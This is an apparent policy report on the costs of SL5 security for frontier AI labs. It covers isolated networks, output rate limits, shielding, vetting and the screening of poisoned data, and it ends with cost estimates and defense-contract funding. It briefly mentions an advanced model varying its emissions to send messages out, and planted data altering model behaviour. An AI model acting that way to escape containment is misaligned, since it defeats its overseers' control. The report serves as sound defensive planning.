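Suppose a lab starts a five-year security program and expects defense work to contribute $20 million in margin each year. At the end of the first year the Pentagon bans the lab, and its remaining defense work winds down evenly over seven months. The lab would collect about $26 million of the planned $100 million, and would have to find the other $74 million elsewhere or leave the program unfinished. A cautious finance chief would therefore treat defense margin as a bonus and pay for the program from steadier income.

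Better security would not have saved Anthropic's contracts, because the dispute was about permitted uses. A lab could lower the risk of losing contracts by accepting whatever terms the Pentagon wants, but it would give up its say over how the military uses its models. It may be able to keep some limits. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and Michael told CNBC in May that such limits were negotiable. Employee opposition can also be an obstacle. In the week of the May announcement, hundreds of Google workers urged their chief executive to turn down classified work.

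Even a lab that never quarrels with the Pentagon could lose its orders to a competitor. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and said his top priority was to have several, because the leading model changes every month or even every week. Vincent also quotes him saying that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. The steady revenue has so far gone to Palantir, which connects the military's systems and kept its place in them while the models inside changed. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, expects its growth in government revenue to last at least another 18 months.

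The dispute may also have cost Anthropic far more than the contracts were worth. Contracts with all government agencies together bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to the share prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that refers to 2025, when revenue was $4.6 billion, they brought in less than $46 million. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has assessed that claim, and the company has an interest in claiming a large loss. If the claim is even roughly right, most of the loss must come from commercial customers or from government sales that Anthropic had hoped to make.

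*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the company's prospectus that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections. A lab that budgets for defense income should weigh that possible loss against the margin it expects.

One case is not enough to estimate how often such a break will happen. Google, OpenAI and xAI took on classified work in the same months, and the Pentagon has not banned any of them. The ban also did not leave Anthropic short of money. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, more than 400 times the maximum value of the agreement it had signed in 2025.

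## What must a lab build to resist the most capable states?

The most detailed public list of what a lab would need to reach SL5 is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force released as version 0.1 in March 2026. The Task Force is a non-profit founded in 2025 whose technical members include security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center operators. Under the draft, a lab would cut its most valuable models off from the internet and keep them in buildings like those the government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. It would also need chips with protections that today's products only partly offer, and it would have to vet its staff about as thoroughly as a private company can.

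The draft SL5 standard covers only part of what a lab would need, because Thiergart and colleagues limited it to 43 requirements that a lab has to plan for years ahead. SL5 would also require most of the controls in existing high-security schemes, such as the one the Pentagon applies to cloud systems that hold secret information. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, kept the version number at 0.1 when they updated the text on June 4, 2026, though a preview of that update contains new rules on staff vetting.

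### The attacker

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to 1 billion dollars. Over four years, the full budget comes to 250,000 dollars per person per year, which might cover little more than salaries and equipment. The attackers also use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, so the budget understates their resources.

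RAND warned in 2024 that security teams cannot judge their protection against states by estimating what an attack would cost, as they often do. A state service uses the same tools in many operations, so one more attack costs it far less than developing the tools did.

RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Eight are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for state services. Strong defenses against one route don't make up for weak defenses against another, because a thief needs only one. A lab with a perfect network could still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, so paying for most of SL5 may provide much less than most of its protection.

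The draft is designed mainly for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Such a model could be worth more to the lab for speeding up its research than for selling to customers, and the network design depends on that assumption.

### An isolated network with a narrow exit

The lab would build an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Training, research and internal use of the protected models would all take place there. The network could span several sites, including offices. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product would not expose the data.

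Inside this network, the weights would sit in weight enclaves, smaller isolated areas for the systems that have to read the weights directly to train the model, run it, fine-tune it or study its internal workings. Only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave. Engineers could not write and run code there interactively, as researchers normally do, so they would experiment in the wider network and send finished code through testing.

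An air gap alone would not stop a state. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as a known way to steal weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add a physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave. Because hardware enforces the limit, even an undetected thief who has defeated every other measure can take data out only at that rate.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Over an ordinary data center link of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in under half an hour. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, the copy would take about 231 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance. But if the lab kept the weights in ten enclaves, each with its own allowance, a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 23 days.

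The limit also restricts legitimate use. A token of text takes about four bytes, so 100 kilobytes per second is about 25,000 tokens per second. That would serve 500 people or programs at 50 tokens per second each, which might suit a research team but not millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the lab could fit more use within the limit by removing the model's intermediate reasoning, summarizing results before they leave, or sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. They concede that the method works only while the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave.

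Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping a thief. The arithmetic suggests that both could be right about different labs, since a limit that an internal research group barely notices would cripple a public chatbot.

A lab could not sell online access to a model on the isolated network, because nothing on that network would be open to the public. RAND's 2024 benchmark, which lists measures for each security level, exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation. RAND called for more research on how to serve customers at SL5, and recommended specialized devices that would hold the weights and let only model outputs through. A lab that followed the 2026 draft before such devices existed would have to delay selling its best model or not sell it at all.

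Sales to the Pentagon would face the same obstacle. A protected model could run at a military site only if that site met the whole SL5 standard and received the weights on encrypted drives. Otherwise the lab would have to sell the Pentagon a model not protected at SL5.

The design also makes it harder to spread a training run over distant data centers. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and enclaves at different sites cannot connect directly. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which the sites train separately and exchange updates once a day by courier.

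### Buildings that block leaked signals

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals through the air and along power lines, and an eavesdropper outside a building can sometimes recover data from them. The US government calls both this problem and the defenses against it TEMPEST. This eavesdropping risk is one reason intelligence agencies work in SCIFs, which are rooms or buildings that meet government standards for handling the most sensitive intelligence.

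The draft adapts those standards. Every computer with a path to protected information, including a researcher's desktop, would have to be in a shielded area. Its walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals, and equipment would stop leaks through the power supply. The area would have no windows unless safety codes required them. Staff would enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them, and could not use wireless devices, cameras or microphones inside. Guards would have five minutes to respond to an alarm where sensitive material lies open, or 15 where staff lock it away.

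The racks that hold the weights need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. This layer also guards against the risk that an advanced model might vary its computer's emissions to send messages out. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the shielded area would run through alarmed conduits, even when the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

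These rules would end remote work for anyone who needs the network, and a research group could use it only from a shielded office with room for the whole group. How much the lab must build depends on what it wants to protect. Thiergart and colleagues would apply only some of the SCIF rules, depending on whether the lab is guarding against theft of weights and keys alone or also against sabotage and the theft of research know-how. Protecting know-how would bring heavier restrictions, and RAND concluded in 2026 that keeping it from highly capable states could require limits on travel and communication as well as remote work.

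### Encryption outside the chip

Encryption protects stored weights, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can use them. AI models run on accelerators, specialized chips that normally take instructions from an ordinary host computer. If the host can read the accelerator's memory, an attacker who takes over the host can copy the weights.

Under the draft, protected data would stay encrypted everywhere except inside the accelerator. The chip would block the host's access to the relevant part of its memory, decrypt the data, compute, encrypt the results and only then restore access. It would also encrypt traffic to other accelerators. Before receiving data, the chip would have to use a key from the factory to prove that it was genuine and running approved software. Tamper protection might erase the data if someone opened the chip.

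Current products offer some of this. Thiergart and colleagues found that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depends on a secure area in the host's processor, and the maker's security claims exclude physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually approved operations to leak data. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC addresses this by checking the order of operations as well as each operation. A lab could instead run only large blocks of computation that it has verified as a whole, which would take more engineering work but no help from a chip maker.

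Chip makers must build most of the other features into a design before it goes to manufacturing. Labs therefore have to request them years ahead. The accelerators that labs already own will not gain these features, so a lab would have to buy new ones for its enclaves.

### Vetting and two-person rules

A state may find it easier to recruit an employee than to break into the network. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by their access to protected models. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one used for US security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and several references. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

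Only staff at the highest level could enter a shielded area without an escort, and at least two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Sensitive operations on weights would need two approvals, at least one from someone at the highest level. A state that had recruited one employee would then have to recruit or deceive a second.

Two-person rules take a lot of staff time. A site that ran around the clock would need two authorized people on duty for all 168 hours of the week, or at least nine full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. Many more people would face personal restrictions. Staff at the third level would report foreign contacts and limit outside jobs, those at the fourth would give notice of travel, and those at the highest would accept limits on what they do after leaving. These rules could make it harder to hire researchers who have offers from less restrictive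 labs.

Some of RAND's experts argued that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical. RAND's compromise was for labs to give researchers narrow software tools that let them work with a model without being able to copy it.

### Suppliers and incoming data

An attacker might also tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab. Under the draft, the lab would keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. It would test a sample of each batch of accelerators to confirm that their security features worked. It would buy critical parts from more than one supplier where possible.

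Data can carry an attack too. Someone could plant text or code on the internet that changes a model's behavior when the model trains on it or reads it. If the lab relied on that model to write its security software, the planted material could give an attacker a way to reach the weights. Under the draft, all outside data therefore goes to a physically separate holding area, where automated tools screen it before it can enter the network and people review whatever the tools flag. This would delay the lab's use of each new dataset or piece of outside code.

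A lab concerned only with weight theft might reasonably spend less on screening data. RAND left training data poisoning out of its 2024 analysis because it considered poisoning unlikely to be part of a theft. Thiergart and colleagues cover more threats because they also want to prevent sabotage and the manipulation of models.

### Which costs recur, and which can labs share?

Thiergart and colleagues say a lab must plan its buildings, hardware and workforce years ahead. The other entries in the table are inferences from what each measure involves.

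| What the lab needs | One-off or recurring | Who could bear the cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network and enclaves | Mostly one-off | Each lab, though labs could share designs | Depends on the buildings |
| Shielded buildings and racks | One-off, plus guards and upkeep | Each lab, or a data center operator with several labs as tenants | Years |
| Accelerators with built-in protection | One-off to develop, then a purchase with each chip generation | Chip makers could spread development over all buyers | Years |
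| Vetting, monitoring and escorts | Recurring | Each lab, though labs could share a vetting service | Years to build the workforce |
| Supplier checks | Recurring | Labs could share inspections of common parts | Probably months to begin |
| Screening of incoming data | Recurring, plus research | Labs could share the research | Unknown |
| Slower research and delayed sales | Recurring | Each lab | Begins when the rules take effect |

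Chip development is the easiest expense to share because one improved design protects every buyer, while slower research is the hardest burden to share because each lab loses its own time.

The Task Force's plan is meant to postpone that loss. The goal is for labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. A lab would put up buildings, order chips and vet staff early, but would not impose the full restrictions until its models were valuable enough to need them. It would therefore need much of the money years before it had full protection. By contrast, the 262 controls in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) take six to 12 months to put in place.

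Even 2028 may be too late. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on the default path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there faster.

### What SL4 leaves out

A lab could stop at SL4. In RAND's 2024 benchmark, SL4 already includes hardware limits on outgoing data and chips that shield the weights from the rest of the computer during computation, two of the most distinctive devices in the Task Force's draft. Moving from SL3 to SL5 therefore includes a good deal of work that SL4 would require anyway. The table shows RAND's main additions at SL5.

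| Area | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Isolated storage with reduced communication | A completely isolated network |
| Leaked signals | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks | Advanced measures, such as added noise and time delays |
| Key hardware | Audits of source code | Mathematical proof that key components behave correctly |
| Access to the weights' location | More guards and a log of every entry | Supervision of everyone who enters |
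| Encryption keys | No rule against recovery systems | No way to recover a lost key |
| Suppliers | Strict lists of approved applications | Only in-house products or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Personal safety | No bodyguard requirement | Protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
| Independent layers of defense | Four | Eight |

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Layers are independent if breaking one does not help an attacker break the next. RAND asks for so many because a state may have a stock of software flaws that nobody else has discovered, and may be able to get through several layers at once.

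Some SL5 measures trade reliability for secrecy. SL5 forbids a recovery system for lost keys because a thief could also use it, so a lab that lost its keys would lose access to its own weights. Engineers also could not plug an outside device into the isolated network to fix an urgent fault. An AI company that sells a service around the clock would find such rules especially hard to accept.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, both on how much protection they add and on what they cost. A lab that stopped at SL4 would avoid the harshest measures but remain exposed to a leading state's top-priority operations. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

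In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, even though its list left out measures that needed novel research or might prove impossible. The 2026 draft calls for screening against hostile data, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, so in that respect its requirements are further from being met than RAND's.

### What money alone cannot buy

Screening is still an unsolved scientific problem. The best current tools cannot reliably detect hostile content from a sophisticated attacker, and Thiergart and colleagues are uncertain whether research will produce the necessary breakthroughs. The lab cannot buy a working detector, but it can fund the research and isolate new data while it waits.

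Long-distance links are uncertain too. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether such a link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If it can't, labs will have to move large amounts of data on physical drives, and training across distant sites may become impossible. A rich lab could concentrate its computers at one site if it found enough power and land. The June update of the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists both problems.

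Staff vetting depends on powers that companies lack. Government investigators can consult records that a private employer cannot legally see, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely a lab can monitor its staff. In the March draft, a lab relied on its own five screening levels and might seek government help. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of the June update, sets out two paths. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance, but it would require the government's agreement and possibly a new law. A lab could adopt its own screening levels without permission, though they would work much better if the government shared information. The Task Force has no settled method for screening foreign citizens or staff in overseas offices.

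The draft also leaves approval of buildings to the lab's own security chief or site manager, whereas intelligence officials normally accredit a SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues question whether that gives meaningful assurance, since the lab would be checking its own work.

Some useful equipment is available only to the government and its contractors. The National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the one in the draft, and the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program gives access to vetted chip manufacturers. The draft requires neither, but Thiergart and colleagues think both could help if the government cooperated. A defense contract might therefore give a lab access to better equipment even if it paid very little, though it is unclear whether a prototype agreement like those of 2025 would be enough to get that access.

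## What would that protection cost?

Nobody appears to have published a dollar total for SL5. For a lab with one gigawatt-scale site, a rough estimate is about $1 billion a year on top of what the lab already spends on security, or about $2.4 billion including the cost of delay and slower research. Many of the inputs are guesses, so either figure could be three or four times too high or too low.

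### What others have said about the price

Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, comes closest to giving a cost estimate. He thinks full-scale SL5 data centers would need "tens of billions in funding", but gives no breakdown. His essay is undated but links to news coverage of OpenAI's Pentagon award, so he must have written it after mid-June 2025.

The sum covers whole data centers, not just the extra cost of securing them. In Nevo's plan, the government would own these sites and run them with companies, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would first fund small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data center is unlikely to get built without government support.

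Thiergart and colleagues put no prices on the 43 requirements in their draft standard. They also leave open several questions that a builder would have to settle before quoting for the work. They have not decided whether shielded racks must meet the full 100-decibel specification or a weaker one, or whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also have not settled how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several shielded areas might share.

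Other writers discuss the cost without estimating it. The newsletter AI Lab Watch calls SL5 "very costly", mainly because it would slow development, and says a company trying to get there in less than a couple of years would probably find it prohibitively expensive. Its author describes these views as impressions from conversations with security people. In *Security*, a talk published in May 2025, Thiergart warned of "prohibitive productivity costs" if labs copied the way government programs split up information. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) compares the task to building Los Alamos but doesn't estimate a price.

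RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives a more optimistic view. It proposes purpose-built sites that would protect models from advanced state attackers, partly with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND says such sites can be built now with proven technologies. They would run models but not train them, so they would cover only part of what a lab needs.

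### What an ordinary site costs

The extra cost of SL5 depends on the size of the site, so the estimate starts with the cost of a typical data center. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, estimates that one with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, owned and run by a large American cloud company, costs $8.5 billion a year.

In that figure, a capital recovery factor converts purchases into yearly costs. If a company's annual cost of capital is *r* and the equipment lasts *n* years, the factor is *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). At 8 percent and five years it is 0.25, so equipment bought for $100 costs $25 a year. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

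These numbers allow a rough reconstruction of what the site costs to build:

- **Electricity.** Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment running at 71 percent of capacity and another 14 percent of power for cooling and other overheads. That comes to about $0.6 billion a year.
- **Building.** TrueLook, a vendor to the construction industry, puts a standard data center at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. At the upper figure, a gigawatt building costs $12 billion, or about $1.6 billion a year.
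- **Servers and networking.** That leaves $6.3 billion a year. Dividing by 0.24 gives a purchase price of about $26 billion. This is a maximum, because the $6.3 billion also has to cover land, taxes, staff and maintenance.

The whole site therefore costs up to about $38 billion, and the building is roughly 31 percent of that. This share is roughly consistent with a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, which expects about 15 percent of AI infrastructure investment to go to land, materials and site development and another 25 percent to the companies that supply power. The building price includes electrical and cooling equipment but no power plants, so its share should fall between 15 percent and the combined 40 percent.

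Nevo's "tens of billions" would thus buy one ordinary gigawatt site, or perhaps two, without any extra security. His figure is compatible with almost any estimate of what that security would cost, so it can't confirm or refute the estimate below.

### Shielded buildings

The cost of the building is uncertain even before shielding. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* reports that the cost per watt of traditional data centers rose 5.5 percent in its 2025 index, and that extensive global benchmarks for AI sites don't yet exist. Epoch AI starts from the same index and adds 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling. TrueLook thinks AI sites can cost $20 million or more per megawatt. The estimate uses $10 billion, $12 billion and $20 billion for its low, central and high cases.

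I found no public price for SCIF-grade construction on this scale, so the premium is an assumption. The central case adds 20 percent, or $2.4 billion. TrueLook puts ordinary data center construction at $600 to $1,100 per square foot, so a 20 percent premium would add $120 to $220 per square foot.

The premium may be smaller. Much of a data center's cost is power and cooling equipment, which costs the same behind a shielded wall. Shielding costs also depend on the area of walls, floors and ceilings, not on megawatts. TrueLook's prices imply that an ordinary data center takes up roughly 11,000 to 17,000 square feet per megawatt. AI sites fit more computing into each square foot, so they have less surface to shield per megawatt.

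On the other hand, the draft standard requires the barrier to stay intact at every opening for power, cooling and fire suppression. A small SCIF has a few such openings, but a gigawatt of liquid-cooled computers needs an enormous number of pipes and power lines, and probably nobody has priced a shield around all of them. The low case therefore adds 5 percent and the high case 50 percent.

The draft also calls for shielded racks inside the weight enclaves. If each rack draws 125 kilowatts, the site has 8,000 racks. Shielding them at an assumed $100,000 per enclosure would cost another $0.8 billion. Researchers need shielded offices too. Space for 1,000 people, at 200 square feet each and $1,000 per square foot, would cost $0.2 billion.

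All of this assumes that the lab plans the shielding before it builds. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that building security in from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way to get it. A lab that had to convert a working site would also lose the site's income during the work. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a new 100-megawatt site brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, closing a one-gigawatt site would cost nearly $2 billion a month in revenue, so a two-month closure would cost more than the central estimate for shielding the building.

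The natural way to test the 20 percent building premium is to compare the cost of the National Security Agency's data center in Utah with that of an ordinary data center of the same size, built in the same years. Until someone makes that comparison, the figure remains untested.

### Guards, engineers and vetting

The yearly staff costs are also assumptions, but they are easier to reason about because they are mostly headcount times pay.

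One guard post staffed around the clock needs about five people once holidays and sick leave are included. Twenty extra posts would need about 100 guards, which would cost about $15 million a year at $150,000 each, including overheads.

Security engineers cost much more. The central case adds 300 of them to monitor the isolated network, test and sign code, and inspect equipment. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for lab staff, they would cost $150 million a year. A lab that added 1,000 engineers at $700,000 each would spend $700 million a year.

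Vetting is cheap by comparison, at $20 million a year if 1,000 people need access to the protected network and screening and monitoring each of them costs $20,000 a year. Upkeep of the shielded areas, at 2 percent of their extra construction cost, adds $68 million a year. The central estimate of the total is about $250 million a year.

This section gives no price for some security work because a lab may not be able to buy it. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack the labs' defenses every quarter in live exercises, using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins. He notes that commercial testers cannot replicate such operations.

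AI could lower the engineering bill. AI Lab Watch expects AI to speed up some kinds of security work dramatically before SL5 becomes necessary, and suggests that companies might focus for now on work AI won't speed up much. That work probably includes buildings and guards but not writing and checking code. A lab that waited for AI to speed up the coding might need far fewer than 300 engineers but would still have to pay for the shielded hall.

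### Chips and software

Some of the technology must be developed before any lab can buy it. In the central case, 200 chip engineers and 300 software engineers work for three years at $500,000 a year each, for a total of $750 million. In the low case, four labs split that cost equally and each pays about $190 million.

A lab working alone could spend far more. Nevo reports that leading labs can have codebases of up to billions of lines, and the lab would also have to pay for all the hardware proofs on RAND's SL5 list. The high estimate is $3 billion, assuming 2,000 engineers work for three years.

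Nevo would give much of this work to the government. He proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develop tools for rewriting and verifying software, and that the government share more of its tamper-proofing technology. If that happened, a lab's own costs might fall below the low case.

The timing of chip purchases could affect the total cost more than development spending does. A lab would need new accelerators for its enclaves. If it waits until its current chips wear out, it pays only the price difference between secure and ordinary chips, but if it is in a hurry, it has to discard working chips. Epoch AI calculates that its gigawatt site would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted only three years, compared with $8.5 billion in its main case. Retiring chips that early would therefore add about $4.5 billion a year, more than four times the central estimate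 for all the other direct costs of SL5. The central estimate excludes this expense because it assumes that the lab buys secure chips on its normal schedule.

### Delay

A more complicated site may take longer to build, and delay is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. In the model, the site is worth about $10 billion over 12 years, including its remaining value at the end. The table shows how much each delay would reduce that value, and the last column multiplies the loss by ten for a gigawatt site.

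| Delay | Loss at 100 megawatts | Loss at 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $1.8 billion |
| 6 months | $353 million | $3.5 billion |
| 1 year | $543 million | $5.4 billion |
| 1.5 years | $877 million | $8.8 billion |

A three-month delay postpones nearly $600 million of revenue but reduces value by only $178 million, because the owner still earns most of the revenue later. The owner also has money tied up in an idle project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that delay makes a lab less competitive, because with less computing power it trains weaker models, wins fewer customers and has worse tools for building the next generation. They stress that their model of the delay is tentative and better at showing trends than exact sums. Multiplying by ten is a further simplification, though they do say that opening the largest data centers months earlier is worth billions.

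The delay SL5 would cause is a separate guess. A data center in the United States takes about 24 months on average to go from approval to running chips. In many places the wait for permits and a grid connection determines the schedule, so security might add almost no delay if builders can install shielding during that wait. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, so a lab that insisted on fully vetted equipment could wait a long time. The estimate uses delays of three, six and 18 months.

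A year's delay at a gigawatt site costs $5.4 billion, more than the central estimate of $4.2 billion for all the extra construction and development. A lab would therefore do better to overpay its builders than to open late. It could also decide to open on schedule with the security work unfinished.

### Slower research

The largest cost, slower research under the isolated network's rules, is probably the hardest to measure. It depends first on how many people the rules apply to.

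Experts disagree about how many people would have to work in secure facilities. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 doesn't require the whole organization to work in a SCIF. He said most work at a lab doesn't need direct access to the weights of the full frontier model, so the rules would apply only to small groups. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would put everyone who uses the isolated network in a shielded office, even people who never touch the weights. The estimate covers scenarios with 300, 1,000 or 3,000 people in shielded offices.

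A lab could also lose some of its researchers to vetting. AI Frontiers reports that, by one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and warns that investigators might be unable to complete checks on many of the people a secret project would want to hire. Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens and that the labs cannot replace them. She considers US clearance procedures too slow for the industry. If vetting rejected or drove away a tenth of a lab's best people, that loss would exceed the price of the checks.

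A remark by AI Lab Watch offers a way to turn slower staff into slower progress. It guesses that AI systems that made a company's employees ten times faster would speed up its overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labor. If progress rises with a fixed power of staff speed, the power is the base-10 logarithm of 3, or about 0.48. The same rule would then apply to a slowdown:

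- If the rules make staff 4 percent slower, progress falls by about 2 percent.
- If they make staff 20 percent slower, progress falls by about 10 percent.
- If they make staff a little over 50 percent slower, progress falls by about 30 percent.

This extrapolates far from one rough guess about a large speedup, but it suggests that rules that feel drastic to researchers may slow the lab as a whole much less, because the computers keep running.

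The estimate assumes that the lab spends $10 billion a year on research, with $8.5 billion going to the site and $1.5 billion to staff and other costs. A 10 percent slowdown would then waste $1 billion a year. This is probably too low for a lab competing closely with others, since a competitor might take its customers. AI Lab Watch makes the same point about any company that adopts SL5 alone, except that the company might become the government's preferred lab.

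The isolated network rules out public access to the models on it, but the cost estimate leaves out lost sales because it assumes that the lab dedicates the site to training and internal research and sells weaker models from other data centers. Thiergart and colleagues have the same main case in mind. Based on the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, a gigawatt site selling access at full capacity would take in nearly $24 billion a year, almost three times what it costs to run. If SL5 forced a lab to stop those sales, the loss would far exceed every other cost.

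### Low, central and high estimates

The next table lists the inputs. The sources support only the cost of the building, the cost of each month of delay and most of the research budget. The rest are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to replace.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary building, 1 gigawatt | $10 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion | TrueLook |
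| Extra for SCIF-grade construction | 5% | 20% | 50% | Assumption |
| Each shielded rack (8,000 racks) | $25,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | Assumption |
| People in shielded offices (200 square feet each) | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Assumption |
| Shielded offices, per square foot | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 | Assumption |
| Extra guards | 50 at $120,000 | 100 at $150,000 | 300 at $200,000 | Assumption |
| Extra security engineers | 100 at $500,000 | 300 at $500,000 | 1,000 at $700,000 | Assumption |
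| Vetting and monitoring, per person per year | $10,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | Assumption |
| Yearly upkeep, share of extra construction | 2% | 2% | 2% | Assumption |
| Chip and software development | $0.19 billion | $0.75 billion | $3 billion | Assumption |
| Delay | 3 months | 6 months | 18 months | Length assumed, price from Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Research slowdown | 2% | 10% | 30% | Assumption |
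| Yearly research spending | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $8.5 billion from Epoch AI, the rest assumed |

The results below were calculated for this report from those inputs and are not a published estimate. They count only what a lab at about SL3 would have to add. All sums are in billions of dollars.

| Cost | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-off** | | | |
| Shielded building | 0.5 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
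| Shielded racks | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Shielded offices | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chip and software development | 0.2 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| One-off total without delay | 0.9 | 4.2 | 16.3 |
| Delay | 1.8 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| One-off total with delay | 2.7 | 7.7 | 25.1 |
| **Per year** | | | |
| Guards, engineers, vetting and upkeep | 0.07 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Slower research | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Yearly total with slower research | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
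| **Everything as a yearly cost** | | | |
| Without delay and slower research | 0.24 | 0.96 | 3.9 |
| With delay and slower research | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.0 |

The last two rows are the ones to compare with a year's income, because they spread the one-off costs over time. They use Epoch AI's factors of 0.13 for buildings, offices and delay, and 0.24 for racks and development.

Excluding the costs of delay and slower research, the central case adds about 11 percent to the site's $8.5 billion yearly cost. The lab would spend about as much on this added protection each year as its strongest attacker might spend on one top-priority operation, for which Thiergart and colleagues allow $1 billion.

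The low column combines every favorable guess and the high column every unfavorable one, so both are extreme. Unfavorable outcomes could well occur together, though, because a lab that rushed would probably pay more for construction, develop its own software instead of sharing, and disrupt its researchers' work more.

A lab could reduce the cost by protecting only 100 megawatts of its gigawatt and leaving the rest at its present security. With the other central inputs unchanged, the direct cost would fall from $0.96 billion to about $0.45 billion a year. Protecting a tenth of the capacity would still cost about half as much because the lab would need the same development work and offices, and most of the staff. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe 100 megawatts as large but no longer the scale at which companies train frontier models. Such a site could run a finished model securely, like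 the sites that RAND proposes, but the lab would have to train the model somewhere less protected, where a thief could copy it first.

Among the direct costs, the shielded building affects the yearly total most. Raising it from its low to its high estimate, with everything else at the central figure, adds about $1.4 billion a year, including upkeep. The same change for development or for security engineers adds between $0.6 billion and $0.7 billion. When delay and slower research are included, the size of the research slowdown affects the total more than any other input. The central total falls to $1.6 billion a year with a 2 percent slowdown and rises to $4.4 billion with a 30 percent slowdown.

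## By what routes could contract money pay for security?

The extra protection for one large site would cost a lab roughly $1 billion a year, not counting the costs of delay and slower research. A lab with a defense contract could spend its profit on security, charge part of the cost to the Pentagon as overhead, or win a much larger order once a prototype works. The Pentagon could also buy the security directly, or refuse to buy from labs that lack it and leave them to pay. Traditional defense companies rely heavily on overhead charges, but a frontier lab would recover almost nothing that way because the Pentagon accounts for so little of its business.

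### Profit on a fixed-amount agreement

The 2025 agreements have fixed prices, so a lab keeps whatever it does not spend on the work, but nothing directs that profit toward security.

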